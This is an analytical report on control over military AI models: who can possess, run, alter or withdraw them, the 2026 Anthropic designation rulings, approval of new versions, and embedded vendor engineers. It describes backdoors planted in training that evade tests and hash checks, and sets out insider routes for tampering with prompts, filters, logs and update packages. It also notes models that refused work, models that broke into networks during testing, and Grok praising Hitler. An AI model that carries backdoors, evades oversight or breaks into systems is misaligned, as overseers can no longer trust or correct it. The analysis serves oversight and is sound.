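An engineer with the weights and control of the server can do nearly anything to a model. Few people on either side of the contract have both, because "holding the weights" covers four powers that often belong to different parties: possessing a copy, running it where sailors can use it, altering it, and withdrawing it from use. A cloud host's staff may store and run a model for years without the tools or permission to train it, while the developer that trained every version may have no access to the copy the Navy uses.

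### Four powers, four places to run a model

If the Navy's assistant calls a model in the developer's own cloud, the developer has all four powers. Its staff can change the weights or filters between questions, and they can close the Navy's account. The Navy can stop sending questions, but it has no copy of the model.

For a classified network, the developer usually gives a copy of the model's weights to the cloud host, which runs the model on separate infrastructure. The host's administrators can then switch the model off, and those with enough access could replace the weights or change the software around them. The developer can train a better version, but someone inside the classified region has to install it.

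An integrator may never hold the weights. Its software routes each request to a model and attaches standing instructions, so the integrator can withdraw a model by sending its requests elsewhere. Users may not notice unless the screen shows which model wrote the answer.

A government office that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines has all four powers. The publisher may have attached licence terms, but it cannot access the office's copy.

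| Power | Developer's cloud | Host's classified region | Integrator's platform | Government machines, open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possessing a copy | Developer | Host and developer | Usually the host, sometimes the integrator | Government, and anyone else who downloads it |
| Running it | Developer | Host | Integrator picks the model, host runs it | Government |
| Altering it | Developer, at any time | Developer trains a new version, host installs it | Integrator changes instructions and routing; new weights come through the host | Government |
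| Withdrawing it | Developer, at once | Host, or the Department by order; the developer can only stop supplying new versions | Integrator, host or Department | Government |

The table shows what each party can do technically. A contract may forbid some of it, and a developer with cleared staff inside the classified region may be able to do more there than the table shows.

### How an update reaches a classified network

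When the developer finishes a better version, commercial customers may get it the same day, but the Secret network has no ordinary connection to the developer.

To deliver a new version, the developer packages the weights with the software needed to run them and records a hash of the file. Cleared staff, usually the host's, scan the package for malicious code and transfer it on approved media or through a one-way link. They check that the hash still matches and install the new version beside the old one. The host and the Department test it, and officials decide whether to accept it. The integrator then switches the assistant to the new version, and a careful host keeps the old one for a while in case the new one has problems.

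The developer must agree to supply the update, the host to install it, the Department to approve it and the integrator to switch to it, so any of them can block it. Fewer parties are needed when one company fills several roles, as Google does when it hosts its own model. Keeping the old version takes far less cooperation because the host only has to leave it running.

A matching hash shows only that nobody altered the file in transit, so it would not reveal a backdoor planted during training. Changes to a filter or a system prompt may skip most of this delivery process.

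### The two designations of March 2026

After the Department excluded Anthropic, the courts had to consider whether a vendor can control a model after delivery. Anthropic had refused to accept "any lawful use" of Claude without its two bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the events and evidence in detail.

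At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. The threats conflict, because designating Anthropic a supply chain risk implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while invoking the Act implies that it is too important to lose.

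Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department and other agencies that depended on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity" with the company. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the Department for up to six months.

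The formal designations followed on March 3 under two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives agencies a similar power over contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic sued on March 9, challenging the Section 3252 designation in San Francisco and the FASCSA designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

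The case for excluding Anthropic rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with the company. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the Department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also warned of "drift", in which the model would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

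### What the sworn evidence showed

Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. Ramasamy swore that the company's part in deployment ends when it provides the model to the Department or a prime contractor, after which it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users type. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic's two bans were therefore contractual promises that it had no technical way to enforce, and it could not directly see whether users were keeping them.

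Ramasamy also described how Anthropic updates Claude. A deployed model does not degrade or change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software, so it has to train a complete replacement. Before each replacement goes into use, the cloud providers and the Department test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic responds to the Department's feedback but neither runs nor supervises the evaluation.

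Ramasamy's account is fairly strong evidence, even though he works for the company whose conduct was in dispute and the judge did not inspect the servers. The Department runs the systems he described and did not contradict him, although it had every reason to do so.

The government gradually narrowed its claims about Anthropic's control over Claude. On March 17 Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. By summer the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access after deployment was "not DoW's true concern". They offered no evidence that Anthropic could affect a deployed model, and Judge Rita Lin took this as a concession that the fear was unfounded. The lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier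 than any other "black box" model.

They did not concede that the next version would be safe. Their remaining argument was that Anthropic might secretly poison a model before delivering it, whatever the contract said. Lin answered that the Department controls when it deploys a new model, and that the Department had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a planted fault. She also noted that the Department had audited its existing Anthropic technology for intrusions and did not claim to have found any wrongdoing.

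Her answer is stronger on the legal point than on the technical one, because realistic test prompts could easily miss a backdoor like those Souly and colleagues planted. The government's remaining fear was therefore technically plausible, but it applies equally to every developer that trains its own model, including those that replaced Anthropic.

OpenAI says it controls its safety stack on the classified network. If so, its staff can change what a deployed system will answer, which is close to what Michael first accused Anthropic of being able to do. The Department accepted this arrangement with OpenAI but excluded Anthropic, which lacked that power, so the companies differed mainly in their contract terms and in how much the Department trusted them.

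### The August ruling for Anthropic

Lin blocked the government's actions with a preliminary injunction on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that section 3252 concerns covert acts and hacks, and that a supplier does not become a saboteur by openly insisting on contract terms. She also concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand.

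Lin's findings on procedure amount to a failure to separate duties inside the government. The Department's own regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, whose office was not bargaining with Anthropic, but Michael wrote the assessment instead. Congress also requires the Secretary to explain which milder measures he considered, and the record contained only a statement that none would be sufficient. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which Lin found hard to reconcile with a belief that the company was a hostile party.

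The ruling left the Department free to stop using Claude. Lin wrote that the Department could choose any supplier and end its contracts lawfully, and that Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor. She objected to the further penalties, such as the order to contractors, which the government conceded had no statutory basis.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Department's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a mission-critical vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Commanders do need to know that a system will respond, but the control Anthropic had reserved was contractual. The most concrete example in the record is Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting, where he says Anthropic's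 leaders told the Department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. A commander who ignored that rule would have broken an agreement, but Claude would have kept running.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Department

The appeals court had already signalled its view on April 8, when it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court contrasted the limited financial harm to one company with the danger of judges managing how the Department obtains AI during a war.

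On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, recounts that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The two judges also relied on Claude's past refusals of government requests and on Anthropic's concerns about the Department's "AI-first" strategy.

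Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The evidence in San Francisco was that Anthropic could not shut down a deployed model. But a model can still decline requests without any action by the company, because refusals learned in training are part of the weights. The strongest technical reading of the majority's concern is probably that a developer can limit a military model in advance through training, without needing access later.

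The examples behind the concern are weaker. One involved refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the agency was using the commercial Claude, not Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority also relied on evidence that Anthropic had called a potential Department operation a breach of its terms. Michael's declaration in the other case is vaguer and describes an unnamed Anthropic executive questioning a use of Claude in a conversation with another vendor. Lin found it undisputed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

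The word "push" is also misleading because, on the evidence before Lin, Anthropic could offer a new model, and the Department could test it and decline to install it. Whether this answers the majority's worry depends on how well those tests work, which neither side proved.

The legal disagreement is over a phrase in FASCSA, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" implies malice because the words around it do. The majority held that the Secretary does not have to find malice. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe's summary, she read FASCSA as requiring the same malicious intent as section 3252, so the Department had used the power unlawfully. The majority did not dispute Lin's reading of section 3252 or her finding that Anthropic had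 no bad motive, so the two rulings are compatible.

The two rulings conflict on motive. Lin found that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. The government had said it feared secret tampering "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", and she concluded from this that accepting the contract would not have protected the company. The majority in Washington found no causal link between Anthropic's speech and its exclusion, and held that the Department acted because negotiations over an essential term had failed.

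The majority's reading could apply to many companies besides Anthropic. If a supplier qualifies merely by being able to manipulate its product, so does every developer that trains and updates its own model. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company would also qualify by threatening to cut off a customer that doesn't pay. In practice, the Secretary would decide which of these suppliers to exclude, and those that argue with him would be most at risk.

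Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. A week later, 17 former senior national security officials filed a brief in support, arguing that the reasons for the designation came after it was made, MeriTalk reported. The court had not ruled on the petition by November 18, when the administration urged it to refuse, according to Foretek (2026) in Law360. Such petitions rarely succeed, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling improve the odds. Meanwhile, the FASCSA designation stands. Steptoe noted in October that the Department had still not posted the formal exclusion order needed to apply it broadly, so contractors could not be sure how far it extended.

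### When a model disappears

The courts spent less time on the simpler risk that a vendor will stop supplying a model commanders have come to need. If the model is installed on a classified network, the effects would normally be gradual. The developer could refuse to renew the agreement, stop training new versions and stop answering questions about faults, but the installed copy would keep running. A developer that hosts the model in its own cloud could cut off access within minutes.

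In 2026 the government itself cut off access to models. On February 27 the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude with immediate effect, and the General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on the platform it runs for other agencies. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. In June the administration used export-control powers to make Anthropic block access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A Washington Examiner commentary, *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*, called this "rushed, opaque, and legally dubious". A military user of a model in a developer's cloud therefore has to consider that another part of the government may order the service to stop.

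Military systems took much longer to change than office tools. A Department memo of March 5 ordered components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, or by September 1. Lin's injunction suspended the order three weeks later but still let the Department change suppliers. In September, Vincent reported that the Department was poised to move its remaining classified work off Claude by October, about seven months after Hegseth's announcement.

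Michael said that Palantir's work had moved to other models months earlier and that users liked the replacements. He had argued for excluding Anthropic, so he had reason to describe the change as painless. Trade associations for government contractors, which opposed the exclusion, told Lin's court of terminated contracts, "workflows thrown into disarray" and members having to re-engineer their products. Both accounts may be accurate. Replacing the model behind a chat window or a summary tool can be quick when the integrator stays and another developer's model is already on the network, but it takes more work when a contractor has tuned and tested a product around one model.

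Anthropic did not cut off the Department during the dispute. The government kept using Claude Gov after the designation, and the Iran war began within days. Lin found that the government had identified no basis to believe that Anthropic had tried to interfere. This is only one case, and Anthropic had offered to help with the transition, but it shows that a static copy on a host's servers can stay in use through a serious dispute between the customer and the developer. A model that depends on the developer's own cloud lacks this protection.

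### Spare suppliers, escrow and lasting licences

The Department's main remedy has been to add suppliers, which works if the second model is ready to use. The Navy command could learn what it would lose by switching if it sent one maintenance question in ten to another developer's model and had its engineers grade the answers. With only a signed agreement, it would not find out until an emergency. If both models run in the same host's data center, the host could withdraw both.

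A lasting licence would give the command the right to keep running a particular version after the agreement ends. For a model on a classified network, this may be the most useful term to negotiate, because the host already has the file and lacks only permission to use it. But unless the licence allowed further tuning, the assistant's faults would remain, and it would have no information about an engine the Navy introduced the following year.

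Escrow is useful when the customer has no copy of the weights. A neutral company stores the weights, the software that runs them and the instructions, and releases them to the customer if the developer goes bankrupt or stops providing the service. Software buyers have long used such arrangements for source code. The agreement has to define the release conditions precisely, because a developer that suspends service over a disputed use will deny that it has abandoned the customer. Somebody should also run the stored copy on another machine from time to time to check that nothing is missing.

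Developers have good reasons to resist both remedies. The weights of a frontier model are their most valuable asset, and a spy or a careless administrator could leak any extra copy. A developer might reasonably accept a lasting licence inside an accredited classified region but refuse to allow copies anywhere else. The published contract language does not specify who keeps the military copy when an agreement ends, so it is unclear whether the Department has obtained either remedy.

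The government can also use compulsion. Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out, and Hegseth raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act. Hegseth chose the designation instead, which left open whether the Act could force a company to train a new version it objects to. An order to leave an existing copy running would be much easier to obey and enforce.

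### Where one person is enough

When a model runs in its developer's own cloud, a single engineer may be able to alter or stop it, and the company can always do either without asking the Department.

On a classified network, the developer's engineers cannot change or stop the model themselves if the arrangement resembles Claude Gov's. An engineer could plant something in the next version, but it would reach users only if the host installed that version and the Department approved it without either noticing the change. The host's administrator is the main concern because they may be able to replace the weights or stop the server alone. In an integrator's platform, an administrator who controls the routing can move every user to a different model in one step.

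On government machines with open weights, one civil servant may have all four powers.

The law is meant to prevent one person from deciding alone to exclude a supplier, so it requires an independent risk assessment, a joint recommendation and a report to Congress. In February 2026, Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion before any of these existed. The office that was negotiating with Anthropic then wrote the only analysis supporting the decision, and the D.C. Circuit let the FASCSA designation stand.

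## Approving a model version for military use

On a classified network like the one that ran Claude Gov, a new version of a model reaches users only if someone on the customer's side approves it. Several officials take part in that decision, but most of them review the system's security. For an ordinary assistant, the command buying it largely decides whether anyone checks its answers.

### Who signs, and on what evidence

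The developer decides first. Its executives release each new version after their staff have tested its general ability and its potential for misuse. They judge its behavior by the company's own standard and for customers in general, so they could reasonably release a version that writes better software but gives slightly worse advice on gas turbines.

DISA bases the cloud host's provisional authorization on an independent assessor's findings about matters such as encryption, staff access and logging. The assessor treats the model's weights like any other large file that needs protection, and can complete the assessment without prompting the model.

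The command's authorizing official, who must be a government employee, then accepts the remaining risk. Under NIST's risk management framework, the official receives the security plan, the assessors' report and a list of unfixed weaknesses.

CDAO or one of the services may also test the model on military tasks. Their testers are well placed to judge its behavior, but the results go to whoever accepts the product for the government, and that person may not treat a poor score as a reason to refuse it.

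Autonomous weapons need a further review under the Department's Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The approving officials consider whether testers have tried the weapon in realistic conditions, whether commanders can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, and whether the weapon is lawful.

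This review is demanding, but few models have to pass it. The Navy's maintenance assistant is not a weapon, and neither is a language model that ranks targets for an officer who makes the final choice, however heavily the officer relies on the ranking. The directive also exempts some supervised defensive systems, and the deputy secretary may waive the senior review, though not the legal one, for urgent military need. Section 1061 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 increases congressional oversight of autonomous weapons, including the Department's legal analysis, according to Lawfare. The Institute for Law & AI lists the provision on waivers for such weapons among the act's most notable.

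| Approval | Who decides | Main evidence | What they judge | Does a new version reopen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's release | Company executives | The company's own tests | General ability and misuse | Yes, every time |
| Cloud accreditation | DISA's authorizing official | Independent assessor's findings | Security of the service | Only if the service changes significantly |
| Permission to operate | The command's authorizing official | Security plan, assessment, list of unfixed weaknesses | Security of the system | Only if she considers the change significant |
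| CDAO or service testing | Varies | Trials on military tasks | Behavior | If the command or the testers choose |
| Directive 3000.09 | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman | Test results and legal review | Behavior, human control and legality | Yes, if the algorithms or uses differ substantially |

### When the developer replaces the model

NIST's framework lets an official approve a system and then monitor it, rather than approve it again after every small repair. A significant change, meaning one likely to have a real effect on the system's security, can lead to a new decision. NIST's examples include a new or upgraded application and a change in how the system processes information. A command could fairly treat new model weights as an upgraded application. It could also conclude that they don't affect security and so don't need a new decision.

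Suppose the Navy's official approved the assistant in March and the developer offers a new version in June. It runs on the same servers, behind the same access rules, and reads the same records, so nearly all of the March security plan is still accurate. But any of the assistant's answers could now be different. If the engineer who fills in the change request calls it a routine update, the official may never look at it.

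Repeating the command's hidden test would help, but the total score can hide new errors. Suppose the old version answered 320 of the 400 questions correctly and the new one answers 328. The new version could have corrected 48 of the old version's wrong answers while getting 40 other questions wrong that the old version got right. One in eight of the answers that sailors could previously trust would then be wrong. The command needs to compare the two versions question by question, and to mark some questions, such as when to shut down an engine, that every replacement must answer correctly.

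Changes smaller than a new model matter too. In July 2025 xAI's Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public and called itself "MechaHitler". In an interview for DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, AI Now Institute scientist Heidy Khlaaf blamed the Grok team's update to the system prompt. If she was right, a rule that required a fresh review only for new weights would have missed the change. A model could also change without review when an application calls it by a general name, because the developer can point that name to a newer version unless the customer has asked to keep the old one.

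### The new models on GenAI.mil

When GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow, according to Vincent. The Department added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026. Its contract dispute with Anthropic, which was unrelated to any test of Claude's answers, ended the plan to add Claude.

The Department announced on February 9 that it was adding ChatGPT, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. Work on a version for controlled unclassified information began that month, and in June an OpenAI official expected it to go live in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Users got ChatGPT 203 days after the announcement. The MeriTalk article also lists Grok as the second model to join the platform, yet Grok opened to users on the same day as ChatGPT. Announcements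 are therefore a poor guide to when a model was approved.

The Department of War's public case for Gemini, ChatGPT Mil and Grok rested mainly on security. In December it described every tool on GenAI.mil as certified at Impact Level 5 and therefore "secure for operational use". It also said that grounding Gemini's answers in Google Search greatly reduced the risk of invented answers, a description of a product feature rather than a test result. In August it announced the same accreditation for ChatGPT Mil without giving the model's version or describing any test of its answers. Grok also has Level 5 accreditation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. OpenAI itself vouched for ChatGPT's behavior, writing in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* that safeguards in the model and the platform promote reliability while "supporting all lawful uses".

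The Department may still have run behavioral tests, since press releases seldom describe test plans and six months leaves time for a good deal of testing. But a service member can learn from the Department only that ChatGPT Mil protects the data, not whether it is reliable for subjects such as contract law.

In this case, bringing in another company's product triggered a review because each product has its own accreditation. Replacing the model inside a product may not trigger one. ChatGPT Mil is a product name, and the Department plans to add features to it "over time". Grok for Government offers automatic, fast and expert modes, and testing only one would reveal little about the others. Users can also build custom assistants on the platform by writing standing instructions. Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, said in mid-2026 that GenAI.mil supported more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards,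 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). No office could examine that many one by one, and most probably do harmless jobs such as filling in travel forms.

The larger replacement took place on classified networks. Emil Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that about 90 percent of the work there had moved off Anthropic's models by September 10. The Department had a strong incentive to keep using systems that had already passed review and change only the model inside them. The rules on significant change are least clear in that situation.

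Stanley's office also wants to speed up the security paperwork. The Department is piloting AI agents to do parts of the authorization process, and Stanley argued that generative AI could handle many compliance tasks that now require people to type "massive pages of documents", according to Edwards. This could free assessors for harder questions. But if a company's model drafts the evidence for approving that company's next model, someone else should check the draft.

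### What the Department disclosed about the 2025 awards

The Department disclosed very little about testing when it bought the models. In the summer of 2025, DefenseScoop asked CDAO whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models before the awards. A defense official replied that the Department would assess the "opportunities and risks" of the models during prototyping and was applying risk management practices throughout. The official declined to elaborate when asked follow-up questions.

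This answer can reasonably be defended, because an award for prototypes does not authorize anyone to use a model in operations, and testing often makes more sense once the buyer knows what the model will do. Khlaaf accepts that some experimental contracts may not need a prior assessment, but she argues that these did because the Department had announced them as addressing critical national security challenges. She also argues that the time between the start of the effort and the awards was much shorter than testing normally takes. She warns that experiments carry their own risks, such as outsiders extracting military data that the Department had used for fine-tuning.

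Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the first head of CDAO's predecessor, was more sympathetic but thought the Department had missed an easy opportunity to say plainly that it would work with the companies to understand their testing. He said that when he ran the earlier office, he told reporters he owed the public some account of testing even if he could not share sensitive details.

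Shanahan also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their weights, because the government could then do much more than it can with ordinary access. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. It did not describe any testing with the Department, but pointed to its own safety testing, public leaderboards and a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. The certificate concerns how a company organises its work, so it is weak evidence about any one model's answers. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond.

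### Half the operational test office

In late May 2025, a few weeks before the first of these awards, Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. That was about half of its previous staff of 94, as reported by MIT Technology Review. Congress created the office in 1983 so that people who do not manage weapons-buying programs would give lawmakers and the Secretary an opinion on whether the weapons work in realistic conditions.

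Hegseth described the work he was cutting as redundant and not required by statute, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The order cut the people who check the services' test plans and can tell Congress when a result is poor. It did not halve the Department's testing, because the services' own test organisations run most of the trials. Under Directive 3000.09, the office also evaluates whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have been tested rigorously.

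Khlaaf said the cut "speaks for itself" and took it as a sign that the Department wanted faster adoption without checks that had existed since the 1980s. The cut probably has little direct effect on a chat assistant, because the office concentrates on large weapons programs and was unlikely to examine one anyway. It matters more for the next step, since the Department now has fewer independent people who could do that job.

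Later legislation has not clearly given the office a role in AI testing. The team that Congress ordered in December 2025 to assess AI models does not include the test director among its many required members, although the Secretary may add others. In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed creating a register of test facilities and allowing regional test hubs. These measures would help testers find places to run tests but would not by themselves replace the staff.

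### Khlaaf's objection to vendors' risk forecasts

While the Department was losing independent testers, it signed the agreements that ask developers to forecast the risks of their own upcoming models. Khlaaf considers this forecasting a conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that letting companies settle questions of risk with life-or-death consequences becomes a "subversion of democratic processes." She also doubts that they are fit to judge these risks, since OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing.

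A developer's interests can lead it to exaggerate a model's power and understate its faults in a forecast. The developer benefits if customers believe its next model will be formidable, so it has some reason to dwell on an arms race or existential danger, as Khlaaf complains. It does not benefit if customers learn that the model often misreads fault codes, but an official deciding whether to release an assistant needs that information more than warnings about an arms race or existential danger.

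The argument for asking the developers anyway is that their engineers know which tests a version failed during development and what they changed afterwards. A government tester who starts from the finished model might take weeks to find the same faults. Even the break-ins support this argument to some extent, because Khlaaf relied on the companies' own disclosures.

The two positions are closer than they look. Khlaaf objects to taking a company's word in place of an independent assessment. Shanahan wants the companies' internal results, but says that confidence also depends on the government's ability to run tests itself. A command can use a developer's forecast as a list of things to test. If the developer predicts that the next version will refuse at least 49 of 50 requests to falsify an inspection record, the command can run the 50 requests and count the refusals. After a few releases,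 it would know how far to trust that developer's predictions. This works only if the Department has staff to do the checking, and Khlaaf's objection is hardest to answer where it does not.

### The authorization acts for fiscal 2026 and 2027

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, orders the Department to build a common way of assessing models. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the provision in its entry *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). The Secretary must set up a team, led by the head of CDAO, by June 1, 2026. The team has until June 1, 2027 to finish a framework covering performance standards, documentation, test procedures, security and compliance with ethical principles. The Secretary must use it to assess every major AI system by January 1, 2028. Congress must receive a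 briefing within 30 days of each step. The team closes at the end of 2030, and another office takes over its duties.

The framework must also set time periods for validating models, the requirement closest to a rule on replacing them. The team could require a new test whenever a developer supplies new weights, or only a check every year or two. An annual check would suit a stable product, but a frontier model could go through several versions between tests.

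The definition of a major system can exclude high-risk systems with few users. A system counts only if it affects an important information system, has at least 500 users a year, and supports military operations or other functions of the Department. GenAI.mil easily qualifies. A model that 60 analysts use to develop targets would not qualify if the Department counts it as a separate system, even though a mistake in developing targets could kill people. The team has to match the depth of its assessment to the risk of each use, so it could also choose to assess small systems, but the 2028 deadline does not apply to them.

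CDAO's leadership of the team is also a problem, because the same office buys models and wants them in use quickly. Under the act, the team's purpose includes enabling "rapid development or procurement" as well as evaluation. There are good reasons to give CDAO the work, since it has the technical staff and knows the products. But the act does not require anyone outside the buying offices to approve a result.

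Other sections of the same act affect which models can be approved. Section 1512 calls for a policy on the security of AI systems within 180 days, or by mid-June 2026, and a report by August 31, according to the summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Section 1532 bars the Department from using AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with case-by-case waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. A command that wants an open model therefore normally cannot choose a Chinese one, even if it scores well on tests.

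The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains a subcommittee's draft from May 2026, which the full committee and both chambers could still change or drop. One section would have CDAO aim to put new AI systems on the Department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, the target Hegseth's January memo had already set. ChatGPT Mil took nearly seven times as long from announcement to launch, but OpenAI and the Department had to build a new service during that period. Adding a newer model to it should be quicker.

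Officials would save time by reusing evidence from earlier approvals and monitoring systems continuously. Reusing evidence is sensible for security controls that have not changed, but it would be a mistake for test scores, which apply to only one version. The draft would partly guard against this mistake by requiring a registry of each system's version history, performance and security status, so an inspector could find out which model was in use on a given day.

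The draft would also require a revision of Directive 3000.09 within a year and a policy for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences the use of force, including the ranking tools that the senior review does not currently cover. The subcommittee's summary refers to "rapid revalidation", but the bill's text would require procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities" after material changes to software, models or data. That wording might mainly shorten the wait for a new version rather than require someone to test it, as a revalidation rule would.

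Another section would create a program for reporting AI incidents and protect service members, civilians and contractors who report in good faith. A vendor's engineer could report that an update had made the assistant worse without fear of losing the contract for that reason alone. After the most serious incidents, the Department would have to confirm that a fix was in place before continuing to use the system.

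### Approvals that depend on one person

By design, the command's authorizing official can refuse any version by herself. She can also admit a replacement by herself by deciding that the change is not significant, though often someone earlier in the process may make that decision. If the same vendor engineer prepares an update and writes its description, a new model can enter service under the old approval with only routine help from the host, unless the host or the command tests it.

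If the developer runs the service, one of its engineers may be able to make such a change without any official's approval.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon without anyone else's approval. The head of CDAO needs an authorizing official's approval to put a model on a command's network, but he leads the team that decides what counts as a good enough model, and his office buys the models that the team will assess. A version of an ordinary assistant outside the new framework can pass every required security approval before any government employee has judged its answers.

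## Vendor engineers inside military organisations

The vendor engineer who prepares an update and describes it as routine may work inside the command that uses the model, with a security clearance and an account on the command's network. Working there helps her fix the problems sailors complain about. It may also give her several powers that a careful process would divide among different people.

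### Where the engineers may work

A forward-deployed engineer works for a vendor inside the customer's organisation. The February 27, 2026 version of OpenAI's agreement provides for such engineers, and The Intercept quotes a list of places where they may go, "including, but not limited to, combatant commands, service components, and theatre components." Combatant commands are the headquarters that run operations in a region, such as the Middle East, or in a field such as cyberwarfare. The components are the forces that each service assigns to them. OpenAI's engineers could therefore work close to staff who plan strikes as well as staff who order spare parts.

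OpenAI says these engineers will hold clearances and will have "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop." This could mean that a researcher must approve each change an engineer makes, or only that researchers are told about changes. Even if approval is required, both people work for OpenAI, so a change would not need anyone from another organisation.

The Department has good reasons to want these engineers nearby. CDAO's head, Cameron Stanley, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that the Department used to keep its users "at arm's length" from the people building their software, and often received tools that were obsolete or solved the wrong problem. In his *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) says Project Maven succeeded because its engineers sat with intelligence analysts and saw them switching between eight disconnected screens. He runs the program he is praising,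 but the argument is sound, because an engineer in California would struggle to work out why a sailor distrusts a repair recommendation.

Having engineers in a command does not necessarily let their employer oversee how the model is used. An engineer may learn about an operation but be forbidden to tell her chief executive, because he has no need to know. The Intercept reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war.

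### Five kinds of access

Neither OpenAI's post nor the contract language that The Intercept quotes specifies which accounts an embedded engineer receives. An engineer who joins the Navy command to support its maintenance assistant might reasonably ask for all five kinds of access below, since each would help her fix faults.

| Access | What she could do with it | A check that might catch her |
|---|---|---|
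| System prompt | Add an instruction to favour one manufacturer's pumps | A second person approves every edit |
| Filters | Loosen a threshold for one group of users | Government staff run a fixed set of test requests every day |
| Fine-tuning jobs | Add examples after the command has approved the set | Somebody else records the hash of the approved file |
| Logs | Read sailors' questions, or delete traces of her own changes | The command keeps a copy that she cannot edit |
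| Update packages | Replace the file before it goes to the classified network | The developer sends the hash to the command separately |

A vendor engineer needs to read the assistant's logs to find out why it failed, but the logs may also contain the command's hidden test questions. If she can also edit the logs, she can change the prompt, restore it later and remove the evidence.

A matching hash on an update package is useful only if it comes from someone other than the person who built the package. If an engineer both builds the package and records its hash, the two will match whatever she put inside.

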